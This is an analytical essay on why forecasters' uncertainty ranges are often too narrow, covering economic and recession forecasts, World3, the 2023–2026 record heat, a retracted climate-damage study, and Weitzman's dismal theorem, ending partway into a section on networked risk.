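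The long-range result is less certain than a factor of two to four suggests. Del Negro could clearly rule out good calibration only for growth forecasts more than six quarters ahead. He couldn't rule it out for inflation at any forecast horizon, because the 90% margin of error always included one, the value that indicates good calibration. Leaving out the COVID years preserved the general pattern but changed the degree of long-range overconfidence, especially for inflation. Forty years of surveys contain thousands of answers but only about 40 yearly outcomes for each quantity, and a single bad year affects every forecaster's score.

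People who forecast financial markets have done at least as badly. Merkle and Schreiber (2024), in *Learning to be overprecise*, studied more than 40,000 ranges that finance professionals gave in a German survey over 20 years. The ranges were too narrow throughout, and the group as a whole did not learn. The psychologist Don Moore describes a study in which American finance chiefs gave ranges that should have contained the return on the S&P 500 share index 80% of the time. The ranges contained it less than a third of the time, and would have had to be about three times as wide to reach 80%. Because share prices are very hard to predict, the finance chiefs should have given wide ranges.

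### Recessions and year-ahead outlooks

Forecasters have a poor record on recessions. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) compared the average private-sector forecast for 63 countries with what happened between 1992 and 2014. They defined a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases.

| When economists made the forecast | Recessions foreseen, out of 153 | False alarms | Average forecast error in recession years |
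|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points too high |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points too high |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points too high |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points too high |

The International Monetary Fund's own forecasts were almost identical. Other counts gave similar results. *The Arcane Art of Predicting Recessions* (Loungani, 2000) found that private forecasters had predicted two of the 60 recessions of the 1990s a year ahead. The economist Andrew Brigden found that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead (reported by BNN Bloomberg, 2019).

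Even a well-calibrated forecaster could have predicted as few as five of the 153 recessions, so this record does not by itself show overconfidence. Suppose growth is normally distributed, averages 3% and falls below zero in 12% of years, which requires a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. A forecaster who knows only this will forecast 3% every year and miss every recession. In recession years the forecast will be 4.3 points too high on average, because those are the years when growth is lowest. The actual error was 5.9 points, so recessions were deeper than the normal curve implies, but a well-calibrated forecaster would still have made most of that error.

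The forecasts made during the recession years reflect worse on economists. By April, economists already had some data, and An and colleagues found that economists had been lowering their forecasts since the middle of the previous year. But they lowered them too slowly, and still expected growth in 69 of the 153 cases.

Most big banks predicted a US recession for 2023, but none occurred. In October 2022, a model run by Bloomberg's economists estimated a 100% chance of a recession within a year. The lack of a recession showed that this estimate was too high, though it would have been consistent with an estimate of 60%.

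Steve Hanke, an economist who had predicted a recession, explained the error in a letter printed in *Whassup with those economists who predicted a recession that then didn't happen?* (2024). He and a colleague changed the expected date but kept their model, which is based on the quantity of money, and he pointed to the enormous growth in money during the pandemic. This explanation may be correct, but forecasters who can always move the date cannot find out that their model is wrong.

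Year-ahead outlooks from banks and advisers are harder to test because most contain no probabilities. *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts* (Mouynes, 2026) graded 135 of them, published by 15 institutions over ten years. Only 16% named the event that later moved markets, and only three explained how it would affect an investor's portfolio. According to Mouynes, the banks' targets for the S&P 500 did worse than a coin toss. The banks predicted a rise for 2022, when the index fell 19%, and were too pessimistic about 2023, when it rose 24%.

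Mouynes used public criteria to judge whether each outlook had named the event, and a second researcher scored every outlook independently. These steps limit the effect of one person's judgment, but both scorers knew what had happened. The article doesn't list the criteria or report how often the scorers agreed. It also doesn't explain how Mouynes chose one market-moving event for each year, when there may have been several. Mouynes runs a geopolitical advisory firm, so the outlooks are competing products.

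The institutions were also all trying to predict the same few events, so a single event that nobody expected could count as up to 15 misses. The 16% figure shows that such outlooks seldom warn investors of what matters most, but it doesn't measure overprecision. An outlook that listed 50 vague risks would be more likely to name the event but no more useful.

### World3

World3, the global model that critics most often call overconfident, came with no stated ranges. A team led by Donella and Dennis Meadows used it for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report to the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with long-term problems. World3 treats the planet as a single region and calculates population, industrial output, food, pollution and remaining resources from 1900 to 2100. In the model, industrial growth uses up resources. As they become scarcer, extracting them takes more machinery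 and labour, which leaves less for new factories and farms. Pollution also reduces harvests and shortens lives.

In the standard run, these effects end growth and cause a collapse during the twenty-first century. Meadows, Meadows and Randers later restated this conclusion in *Beyond the Limits*. They wrote that if the trends of 1972 continued unchanged, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, and the "most probable result" would be a sudden decline in population and industrial capacity. They added that people could change the trends, which makes the conclusion a projection, but "most probable" reads like a forecast, and they gave no numerical probability.

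The result depends mainly on exponential growth. If the world has enough of a resource for 250 years at today's rate of use, and use grows by 3% a year, the resource runs out in ln(1 + 0.03 × 250)/0.03 = 71 years. Twice as much lasts only 92 years. A modeller can therefore be very wrong about the size of the stock and still get the date it runs out roughly right, provided use keeps growing.

William Nordhaus, the economist who built DICE, challenged that condition in *Lethal Model 2* (1992). He argued that the Limits models left out continuing technological progress and rested on equations with little support from data. If efficiency also improves by 3% a year, use stops growing and the 250-year supply lasts 250 years. The dispute therefore depends on how fast technology improves, and neither side's model can settle that, because World3's standard run assumes that technology does not keep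 up, while DICE takes a path for rising productivity as an input.

Later comparisons with data have given different results. Graham Turner found in 2008, and again in 2012, that the standard run fitted best. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared the data with four scenarios and found that two others fitted best. One starts with more resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution, while the other assumes rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023) suggests that the disagreement may come partly from different ways of measuring the fit. Herrington also used a later version of the model. Herrington explains in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* that the team had updated World3 for each of its three books, the last published in 2004.

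A good fit so far is weak evidence for collapse, because the scenarios follow similar paths for decades and data from those decades can't show which one the world is following. Only data from after 2004 can test the 2004 version. In the original standard run, industrial output per person starts to fall early in this century. Actual output per person has kept growing, which is evidence against that run but not against a later peak. World3 can't show whether modellers' ranges are too narrow. It is a better example of structural error, because whether its simulated world collapses depends on one disputed assumption about technology.

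### Why the ranges are too narrow

Incentives may be one reason so few economists forecast recessions. An and colleagues note that an economist may lose more reputation from a false alarm than they would gain from a correct warning. But economists also miss booms, which fear of a false alarm about a recession can't explain. Even in December of a boom year, their average forecast was about 1.5 points too low. An and colleagues therefore think a lack of information explains more than a lack of incentives, although a general reluctance to stand out would fit both errors.

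Reputation is also a poor explanation for the overly narrow ranges in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The organisers publish the answers without names, so the economists gain no public credit for sounding sure.

People who are scored on their forecasts seem to do better, but the record of forecasting platforms doesn't show that incentives corrected anyone's overconfidence. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four platforms. The platforms' probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. But these are collective forecasts, and pooling forecasts that differ widens the range by itself. If two economists each state a standard deviation of one percentage point, and one expects 1% growth while the other expects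 3%, their pooled forecast has a variance of 2, twice that of either economist's forecast. Each economist can therefore be overprecise while the pool is well calibrated.

A second explanation is that forecasters trust their own information too much. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, studied how economists in the US survey revised their forecasts from one quarter to the next. The survey form shows everyone the latest official figures, so the team could separate the effect of public news from the effect of everything else the economists had learned or believed. The economists held on too firmly to their earlier views, overreacted to their private information and, in most cases, underreacted to the public news.

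Adam and colleagues estimate that the economists understated the noise in their private information by a factor of two to five. Understating the noise makes a stated range too narrow. Suppose an economist's forecast has an error variance of 1 before some private information arrives, and the information has an error variance of 4. The best forecast gives the information a weight of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. An economist who understates the noise's standard deviation by a factor of two takes its variance to be 1 and gives the information a weight of 50%. The economist then states a variance of 0.5, but the true variance is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.25. The expected squared error is therefore 2.5 times the stated variance, which is within the range that Del Negro found for long-range forecasts. The forecast is also worse than before the information arrived, when its error variance was 1.

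This is good but indirect evidence that economists misjudge what they know. Adam and colleagues inferred the factor of two to five from revisions of central forecasts, not from stated ranges. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, also found that forecasters revise too much, but noted that strategic motives could cause this too. An economist who wants to be noticed may exaggerate any private information that sets the forecast apart. Adam and colleagues tested their own explanation by replacing each economist's private information with the group's average. Errors fell, as they should if much of the private information was noise.

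Trust in private information may also explain why ranges are worst for forecasts far ahead. Del Negro cites earlier research showing that economists disagree more the further ahead they look, which suggests that they use different models as well as different data. Recent figures keep forecasts for the next few months close together, but economists rely more on their models when forecasting two years ahead. A range calculated within one model leaves out the chance that another economist's model is right.

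Forecasters may also mistake calm periods for stable ones. The economists' stated uncertainty about growth fell between the 1980s and the early 1990s, as they noticed that recessions had become milder. It rose a little after the 2008 financial crisis and doubled in 2020, after the pandemic had arrived. Their uncertainty about inflation fell after 2011 and did not rise dramatically between 2020 and 2022, even though inflation reached its highest level in four decades.

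A calm spell is weak evidence about rare shocks, although it is reasonable to narrow a range in calm times. Suppose one year in 20 is turbulent on average, and the standard deviation is five points in turbulent years and one point in calm years. A forecaster who has seen only calm years will state a variance of 1, while the long-run average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 25 = 2.2. That difference is again enough to produce a ratio like Del Negro's.

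Rare shocks can't be the whole explanation, though, because forecasters also miss in ordinary years. If economists who claimed to be 53% confident were well calibrated in 19 years out of 20 and always wrong in the twentieth, they would still be right about 50% of the time, but Campbell and Moore found that they were right 23% of the time. The German finance professionals were overprecise through all 20 years, including the quiet ones.

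Merkle and Schreiber found that those professionals sensibly narrowed their ranges after a hit and widened them after a miss, but not by enough to become well calibrated. This suggests why experience didn't correct their overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster makes the range 5% narrower after every hit. For the range to contain the truth 90% of the time, there must be nine hits for every miss, so the forecaster has to make it about 59% wider after each miss to offset the narrowing. A forecaster who widens it by 20% ends up being right about 78% of the time, and one who widens it by 5% only about half the time. Merkle and Schreiber think the best explanation is self-attribution bias, the habit of crediting successes to skill and blaming failures on bad luck. Someone who blames a miss on bad luck sees little reason to make the next range much wider.

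## Whether recent climate surprises show gaps in the models

Modellers have a good record on global average temperature, so a large error there would be more worrying than a failure to predict a recession. In 2023 the planet became much hotter than climate scientists had expected. A year later, researchers published an estimate of climate damage far above most earlier ones, but they have since retracted it. Surprises like these can come from bad data, wrong equations, faulty statistics or ordinary variability. A separate theoretical dispute, which began in 2009, is over whether a model can give any usable figure when the worst outcomes are bad enough.

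### The heat of 2023 and 2024

The average global temperature in 2023 beat the previous record, set in 2016, by 0.17°C, the largest margin in 140 years. In March 2024 Gavin Schmidt, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, wrote in *Nature* that the year was about 0.2°C warmer than known factors explained. Past experience suggested that temperatures would settle by August. If they didn't, he wrote, the world would be in "uncharted territory", and warming might already be changing how the climate system works.

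Temperatures did not fall when expected. The year 2024 was even hotter than 2023, and the heat lasted for 18 months after the peak of El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that raises temperatures worldwide. In *What are the causes of recent record-high global temperatures?*, Hausfather (2025) compared both years with the long-term trend and estimated how much warming each known factor had added.

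| Factor | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| El Niño | 0.01°C | 0.13°C |
| Less sulphur pollution from ships and other sources | 0.04°C | 0.05°C |
| A strong peak in the sun's 11-year cycle | 0.04°C | 0.07°C |
| The 2022 eruption of an undersea volcano in Tonga | −0.01°C | −0.02°C |
| Total | 0.08°C | 0.23°C |
| Observed excess over the trend | 0.18°C | 0.25°C |

These factors explain nearly all of the excess in 2024 but only about half of it in 2023. The El Niño figure has a margin of error of ±0.13°C, which also covers other natural fluctuations, so the unexplained 0.10°C could be chance. El Niño may also have added more warming than the table shows. The heat arrived about four months before the Pacific's temperature peaked, which has not happened in any other El Niño in modern records. One suggested reason is that the Pacific had just come out of an unusually long La Niña, the cool opposite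 phase.

Ship fuel is the most disputed factor. Since 2020, an international rule has cut the sulphur in ship fuel by about 80%. Sulphur pollution reflects sunlight and brightens clouds, so cleaner air lets in more heat. Seven of eight studies estimated the resulting warming at 0.03–0.08°C. The eighth, led by James Hansen, estimated it at 0.2°C, which would account for almost all the unusual heat.

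Satellites also recorded a fall in low cloud, which made the planet reflect less sunlight. Goessling, Rackow and Jung (2025), in *Recent global temperature surge intensified by record-low planetary albedo*, calculated that 2023 would have been about 0.23°C cooler without the loss of reflectivity since December 2020. This figure can't simply be added to the table as another row, because cleaner air may warm the planet by reducing cloud, and adding the two effects could count some of the heat twice.

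The cause of the cloud loss matters more for the models than the size of the effect. If the loss is natural, the clouds should return. If cleaner air caused it, pollution has a stronger effect on clouds than the models calculate. If warming itself is thinning the clouds, the planet is more sensitive to carbon dioxide than most models assume. Either of the last two causes would mean the models' approximate formulas for clouds are wrong. Hausfather thinks natural variability is unlikely to be the main cause, because cloud cover was fairly stable until 2015, but the satellite record is too short to rule it out.

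Farago, McBride and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of the influence of anthropogenic and natural Factors...*, fitted a simple climate model to 170 years of data. They attribute most of the 0.3°C rise between 2022 and 2023 to the oceans: 0.09°C to the Pacific, 0.08°C to an unusual temperature pattern in the Indian Ocean and 0.07°C to a very warm North Atlantic. They attribute another 0.03°C to the sun. Ship fuel adds 0.03–0.04°C by the end of 2024.

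Farago and colleagues' figure for the Pacific nearly agrees with Hausfather's once both are measured from the same starting point. Theirs is seven times as large because they measure from 2022, when La Niña was cooling the planet by about 0.07°C, while Hausfather measures from the trend. His figures give a change of 0.08°C from 2022 to 2023. The warmth of the North Atlantic is a weaker explanation, because it is part of the global warmth that needs explaining. Farago and colleagues say it is unclear whether that ocean's heat came from natural variability or from an outside cause such as pollution.

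### Whether the heat was outside the models' range

How rare the heat of 2023 and 2024 appears depends on the estimate of the underlying warming trend. Hausfather found that fluctuations as large as those of 2023 should occur about once in 25 years, and those of 2024 once in 88. His figure for 2024 used a trend of 1.30°C above pre-industrial temperatures and an observed value of 1.55°C. Another team put human-caused warming at 1.36°C and the observed value at 1.52°C. With those numbers, Hausfather's method gives a frequency of once in 18 years for 2024.

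Michael Mann, a climate scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks there was never much to explain. Mann, Steinman and colleagues (2026), in *2024 global temperature record is consistent with model-predicted warming*, split each year's temperature into two parts:

temperature = response to outside causes + natural variability

The outside causes include greenhouse gases, pollution, volcanoes and the sun. To estimate their effect, the team averaged up to 44 climate models, which cancels most of the natural ups and downs in each run, and scaled the average to fit observations from 1880 to 2022. They treated the difference between this curve and the real temperatures as natural variability. They then generated 40,000 artificial histories based on the size of that variability and how long warm and cool spells lasted, and counted how many were hotter than the real world in each record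 year.

They did this with three temperature datasets, and with and without the models that other researchers consider too sensitive to carbon dioxide. The temperature of 2024 had a chance of about 12% on average, and that of 2023 had a chance of 18–32%. Only 1998 was unusual, with a chance of about 2.5%. Without human-caused warming, none of the 40,000 histories reached any of the recent records.

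The chance of a year like 2024 was 4–6% with NASA's data and 15–19% with data from Berkeley Earth, an American research group. Even a 4% chance is no reason to reject a model, since a year that unlikely should occur about once in 25 years of forecasts.

10 New Insights in Climate Science's *Evidence, uncertainty, and questions around record warm years 2023/2024*, by contrast, concludes that the trend and typical fluctuations can't fully explain the surge. The two conclusions partly answer different questions. Mann and colleagues ask how often any year would be as hot as 2024, regardless of conditions in the Pacific. Schmidt had asked how hot 2023 should have been, given that it began in La Niña. A temperature can be fairly ordinary by Mann's standard but still surprising by Schmidt's. Terhaar and colleagues instead looked at the size of the jump in sea temperatures, and estimated that one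 this large should happen once in 512 years. Mann and colleagues object that this method doesn't properly separate natural variability from human-caused warming.

A test of one year also has little power to detect a small gap in the models. Suppose natural variability has a standard deviation of 0.12°C, and 2024 was 0.14°C above the models' curve. If the models lack nothing, the probability of a year at least that hot is about 12%. If a missing process added 0.10°C, natural variability had to add only 0.04°C, and the probability rises to 37%. A scientist who calculated only the 12% would call the heat consistent with the models, even if the missing process had caused more than two-thirds of the excess.

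Mann and colleagues' method treats every departure from the curve as natural variability, including those that come from past errors in the models. This widens the range of temperatures that look normal. Their result is good evidence that the heat doesn't refute the models, but weaker evidence that the models are complete.

### Hansen's alternative

Hansen believes the models contain two errors that offset each other and so stayed hidden for decades. Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, argue that doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet by 4–5°C, compared with the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C, and that sulphur and similar pollution has cooled it more than the IPCC thinks.

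Greenhouse gases added about 0.45 watts per square metre of forcing per decade between 1970 and 2005. If the cooling from pollution stayed constant over that period, as in the IPCC's best estimate, a climate sensitivity of 3°C fits the observed temperatures. If that cooling grew by 0.5 watts per square metre, the net forcing rose by only about 0.3 watts per square metre per decade. Two-thirds of the forcing then produced the same warming, so the sensitivity must be 50% higher, at 4.5°C. Past temperatures fit both cases, and nobody measured the pollution's effect directly to show which is right. The difference becomes visible when the air gets cleaner, because warming is then much faster in the second case.

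Besides recent temperatures, Hansen and colleagues cite evidence that the last ice age was about 7°C colder than the period that followed, the satellite record of reflected sunlight, and the last time ice covered the whole planet, some 600 million years ago. They say they are more than 99% certain that climate sensitivity is well above 3°C. Other climate scientists are less sure. Hausfather's central estimate is about 3.5°C, and the IPCC's very likely range of 2–5°C already includes Hansen's figure of 4.5°C. If Hansen is right, the IPCC's central estimate was too low, but its range was wide enough. However, specialists have disagreed about climate sensitivity for decades, and 99% certainty about it would need a very good record to justify it.

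### What 2026 has added

Few forecasters expected 2026 to be the warmest year on record. Berkeley Earth's *Global Temperature Report for 2025* predicted that it would be roughly the fourth-warmest. In December 2025 Hausfather forecast 1.41°C, with a range of 1.27–1.55°C, as he reports in *Why Hansen may end up being right about 2026* (Skeptical Science, 2026). On 30 April Hansen and colleagues predicted that 2026 would be warmer than 2024, and that 2027 would be warmer still. Mann's team gave no figure for 2026, but Mann's co-author Byron Steinman said that nobody should be surprised when the next big El Niño breaks the record (quoted in Perkins, *Heating Up to Expectations*, 2026).

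A very big El Niño then arrived. Hausfather raised his forecast to 1.46°C in June and 1.50°C in July. *State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026), published on 3 November, raised it again to 1.52°C, with a 67% chance of a record in the average of six datasets. Between March and July, the stronger El Niño forecast accounted for about 84% of the rise in his odds of a record, and observed temperatures contributed little.

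*The first month above 2C* (Hausfather, 2026) reports that November averaged 2.05°C above pre-industrial temperatures in ERA5, the dataset of the European climate service Copernicus. It was the first month above 2°C and beat the previous record by 0.27°C. On 6 November, Copernicus had given 2026 only a 20% chance of equalling or beating 2024, according to *2026 'most likely' to be second-hottest year on record* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). By 2 December the two years were level in its data, at about 1.6°C.

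The estimate of 1.52°C, made before the November data, is near the top of Hausfather's original range, so the final figure may fall just inside or just outside it. Whether the year counts as a record may depend on the dataset. In early November the chance of a record ranged from 97% in Berkeley Earth's data to less than 20% in ERA5, mainly because 2024 was harder to beat in some datasets than in others. Hansen's prediction was about NASA's dataset, where a record was likely.

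NPR's *'Crazy' November record heat hit levels not expected until the 2030s* (2026) describes a more direct comparison with climate models. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, checked when 45 models from about 2019 first simulated a month above 2°C. The midpoint of those dates was 2034, eight years after such a month occurred.

A strong El Niño could account for most of that gap. Human-caused warming is now about 0.27°C a decade, according to an estimate in Earth System Science Data, or about 0.22°C over eight years. Samantha Burgess of Copernicus told reporters that an El Niño usually adds about 0.2°C to global temperatures and that this one may add twice as much. That extra 0.2°C would bring the first month above 2°C forward by about seven years. This probably overstates the effect, because the models also simulate El Niños, and their first month above 2°C is likely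 to come during a strong one. The margin over 2°C was also only 0.05°C, and datasets have differed by up to 0.1°C.

Hansen was right about 2026 earlier than most forecasters, but that doesn't show he was right about the cause. Hausfather's forecast uses only the past trend, the state of the Pacific and the temperatures so far, without assuming anything about pollution or climate sensitivity. By July it gave 1.70°C for 2027, the same figure Hansen had predicted in December 2025, so that figure can't be used to tell whether Hansen's explanation is correct. Hausfather expects the years after El Niño, and measurements of the planet's energy balance, to be more informative.

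Those measurements are the best evidence so far of a gap in the equations. The planet absorbed about 0.5 watts per square metre more than it radiated in the 2000s, and over the past decade the difference was about 1.25 watts. *10 New Insights in Climate Science* places the imbalance of 2022–23 at the upper end of what models predicted and warns that models may increasingly underestimate the pace of warming. But Carbon Brief's *State of the climate* report on 2025 found that year's temperature almost identical to the IPCC's central projection. Most of the unusual heat since 2023 therefore looks like ordinary variability on top of a trend that the models have roughly right. Known changes in sunlight and pollution explain some of the rest. The equations may be wrong about clouds, but a few hot years aren't enough to show by how much.

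### A damage estimate that depended on Uzbekistan

Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature* in April 2024. They estimated that by 2049 climate change would make average income 19% lower than it would otherwise be, a loss of $38 trillion a year. They said past emissions had already made most of this loss unavoidable.

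The team used records of economic output from more than 1,600 regions over about 40 years. They measured how growth in each region changed after unusually hot or wet years, allowing for effects up to about a decade later. They then applied those relationships to projected temperatures and rainfall.

In August 2025, *Nature* published two critiques. In the first, Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang noted that the study's projected loss for 2100 under high emissions, 62%, was about three times as large as similar earlier estimates. They traced the difference to faulty figures for Uzbekistan, one of 83 countries in the data. When they removed that country, the projected loss fell to 23%.

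One country can move a worldwide average this far because regression, the statistical method used, gives great weight to extreme values. Suppose 99 regions each lose one percentage point of growth for every degree of warming, and a faulty record makes the hundredth appear to lose 60. If temperature varies equally in all 100, the estimated loss is (99 × 1 + 60)/100, or 1.59 points, which is 59% higher than if the hundredth region had also lost one point. The projection then applies that inflated figure to the whole world in every year of further warming.

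The second critique, by Christof Schötz of the Technical University of Munich and the Potsdam Institute, concerned the stated range, which the original study calculated by treating the errors for neighbouring regions as independent. But the provinces of one country share recessions, a statistical office and much of their weather. If 1,600 regions form groups of 16, and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the regions provide only as much information as 400 independent ones, and the true margin of error is twice the stated one.

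The Potsdam team corrected the Uzbek data for 1995–1999, adjusted for changes in data sources and for long-term trends, and allowed for correlation between nearby regions.

| Result | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of income by mid-century | 19% | 17% |
| Stated range for that loss | 11–29% | 6–31% |
| Probability that damages differ between emission paths by 2050 | 99% | 90% |

The new range is about 1.4 times as wide as the original. The team had given the original range a probability of about two-thirds, but if the revised range is right, the original would contain the true value only about half the time. The last row gives the chance that cutting emissions would not make a visible difference to income as early as 2050. That chance has risen from 1% to 10%, which doesn't mean that climate damage itself has become doubtful.

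The authors retracted the paper in December 2025, agreeing that the changes were too large for a correction (Retraction Watch, 2025). In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), the institute and the authors take full responsibility for the error and thank the critics by name. They maintain that damages by mid-century are substantial and exceed the cost of cutting emissions.

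A revised version has been public as a preprint since August 2025. At the time of the retraction, it had not been peer reviewed, and the authors planned to resubmit it. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision did not resolve his objection, because it still ignores correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. He had argued in his critique that a proper correction would leave the results statistically insignificant. The authors replied that the correlations they found weakened with distance.

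The central estimate is also less certain than the small change from 19% to 17% suggests. Bearpark and colleagues removed Uzbekistan and estimated a much smaller loss, while the Potsdam team kept it, corrected the data, changed the method and estimated nearly the same loss as before. A result that depends so heavily on how researchers treat one country should have a wider range than either version gives.

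By then, the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of more than 140 central banks and supervisors, had used the study's original damage estimates in the climate scenarios it published in November 2024. Banks and regulators use these scenarios to test whether lenders could survive various futures. The error in the Uzbekistan data would have affected these tests, even at banks that never saw the data.

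The retraction resulted from faulty data and statistics, which outsiders could find because they could inspect the data. A larger disagreement about the equations remains. DICE's damage curve implies a loss of about 1.4% of output at 2°C of warming. The world may be close to 2°C by mid-century, when the revised Potsdam study projects a loss of 6–31%. The two measure damage somewhat differently, but not enough to explain such a large difference.

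Much of the gap comes from how long the harm lasts. Suppose ten hot years in a row each cut output by 1%. In the tenth year, the economy is 1% poorer if output recovers fully from each loss by the next year, and almost 10% poorer if the losses are permanent. The Potsdam team let losses build up over several years and persist, while DICE links each year's damage to that year's temperature. Each study's range holds only if its assumption about persistence is right, so neither range includes the other study's estimate.

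### Damage nobody has observed

The equations differ even more at temperatures for which no economic data exist. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed another damage curve in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2012). At 3°C, it gives almost the same damages as the DICE-2023 curve.

| Warming | Loss of output in DICE-2023 | Loss of output in Weitzman's curve |
|---|---|---|
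| 3°C | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 4.5°C | 7.0% | 15% |
| 6°C | 12% | 50% |
| 12°C | 50% | 99% |

We cannot tell from observations which of the two is right, because the world has not warmed by even 3°C. Yet any calculation that includes a chance of greater warming has to assume some figure for the damage. Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013) that such models are "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". He objected that modellers choose the damage curve and the discount rate with little basis in theory or data, and that the precise-looking results hide this.

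Weitzman had already made a more radical argument, which he called the dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). If the distribution of possible harm has a fat enough tail, the expected loss has no finite value, and comparing costs with benefits no longer gives a meaningful answer.

The argument begins with how much money is worth to people who have little of it. Economists often assume that the value of one extra unit of consumption is proportional to C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable to them. As consumption approaches zero, this value rises without limit.

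Weitzman supposes that the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution with an unknown standard deviation, which has to be estimated from limited data. A careful forecaster then averages over all the standard deviations consistent with the data, including some very large ones. The result is Student's t distribution, which has a power-law tail that gets thinner with more data but never disappears. With the equivalent of ten observations, the chance of an outcome more than six standard deviations below the average is about one in 15,000, compared with about one in a billion under a normal curve with a known standard deviation. Weitzman gets a power law from a single layer of uncertainty because the unknown standard deviation has no upper limit, whereas Taleb's argument about errors requires endless layers.

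The last step multiplies the probability of each possible future by the value of an extra unit of consumption in it, then adds up the results. Consider a series of futures, each with half the consumption of the one before, where an extra unit is worth four times as much. If each future is less than a quarter as likely as the one before, it contributes less to the total, and the total can be finite. Under a normal curve, the probabilities eventually fall much faster than this, but in a power-law tail they fall ever more slowly, and the contributions eventually grow. The total is then infinite, which implies that people today should give up almost everything they have to make the future slightly safer.

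Weitzman did not recommend this. He avoided the infinity by limiting how bad things could get, and he tied that limit to the value people place on the survival of civilisation. The answer then depends on the limit, and nobody has data that could show which limit is right. Suppose each further halving of consumption is half as likely as the last, so that the contributions to the total are 2, 4, 8 and so on. An economist who stops after three halvings, at an eighth of today's consumption, gets a total of 14. One who stops after six, at 1.6% of today's consumption, gets 126.

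William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is very fat and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption falls towards zero. He found the second condition implausible, since people don't give up all they own to avoid a tiny risk of death. The same reasoning could also justify unlimited spending to prevent an asteroid strike or any other conceivable catastrophe.

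A calculation supports his doubts about the second condition. Suppose the chance of at least n halvings is proportional to n^(−10), as it is for large n in a tail based on ten observations. With η = 2, the contributions shrink for the first eight halvings and then grow. Eight halvings would reduce an income of $10,000 a year to $39. Everyone would have died long before then, so the infinity arises because the equation keeps raising the value of extra money at incomes too low to survive on.

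Nordhaus also tested extreme settings in DICE. Catastrophe occurred only when the climate was very sensitive, damage rose very steeply with temperature, and governments didn't react as the harm became clear. He concluded that policy could still prevent most of the worst outcomes. That protection depends on timely warning, so it would be lost if the world crossed a threshold before anyone noticed.

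Pindyck's reply, *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), put an upper limit on the value of an extra unit of consumption. This makes the expected loss finite, so a fat tail alone no longer determines how much to spend. If the limit is 100 times today's value and η = 2, it applies once consumption falls to a tenth of today's level. A 1% chance of that fall then counts ten times as much as a 0.1% chance of total collapse. A distribution with a thin tail but a high chance of serious harm can therefore justify more spending than one with a fat tail. Pindyck added that society faces several possible catastrophes, including pandemics and nuclear terrorism, and can't spend everything it has on each.

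These replies remove the infinity but don't answer Weitzman's practical point. An economist can always choose a limit that makes the total finite, but the amount a government should spend then depends largely on which limit is chosen. Pindyck largely agrees, which is why he distrusts the models' figures, but he still favours action against climate change as a form of insurance.

Extreme warming looks less likely than it did in 2009. Weitzman averaged 22 studies and estimated about a 5% chance that doubled carbon dioxide would warm the planet by more than 7°C. The IPCC's current range of 2–5°C implies a 5% chance of warming above about 5°C, and even Hansen's estimate doesn't go above that. This is consistent with the theorem, since more evidence about the climate has made extreme warming less likely without excluding it. Economists have made much less progress in estimating what such warming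 would cost.

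## Whether closer global links make large shocks more or less likely

Trade, loans and travel let a failure in one place cause failures elsewhere, but they also let customers find other suppliers and spread a loss across many lenders. Some researchers think global networks have become dense enough to be unstable, while many economists think the same networks have made most countries' incomes steadier. In models of banks and supply chains, links that absorb small shocks can spread large ones, so both views may be right. In 2026 a war closed one of the world's main oil routes, a rare test of how large a shock the world economy can absorb.

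### Disasters without mistakes

In *Globally networked risks and how to respond* (2013), the physicist Dirk Helbing argues that a strongly connected system can get out of control even if everyone in it is skilled, well informed and doing their best. His clearest example is a crowd, where people standing close together push one another. At low densities the pushes die away, but above a critical density they add up to waves that knock people over, and some suffocate. Policing people's behaviour can't prevent this, because the pushing is unintentional.

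Helbing thinks global systems are moving towards thresholds of this kind as they grow, add links, keep less in reserve and change faster. He illustrates the danger with a simulated epidemic in 2,500 places, most of which have four neighbours. At each step, an infected place has an 8% chance of infecting each neighbour and a 40% chance of recovering, so it infects about 4 × 0.08/0.4 = 0.8 others before it recovers, and outbreaks tend to die out. With six neighbours, it would infect about 1.2 others, and outbreaks would tend to grow.

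Recovery also costs money in this simulation. Each healthy place earns one unit per step and each recovery costs 80, so even 2,500 healthy places can pay for only 31 recoveries at a time. If the infection uses up the budget, recoveries stop and the infection spreads explosively.

In another of Helbing's simulations, fifty players moved around a network and played a game in which the group did best if everyone cooperated, but each player could gain by cheating. Adding links increased cooperation up to a certain density and then destroyed it.

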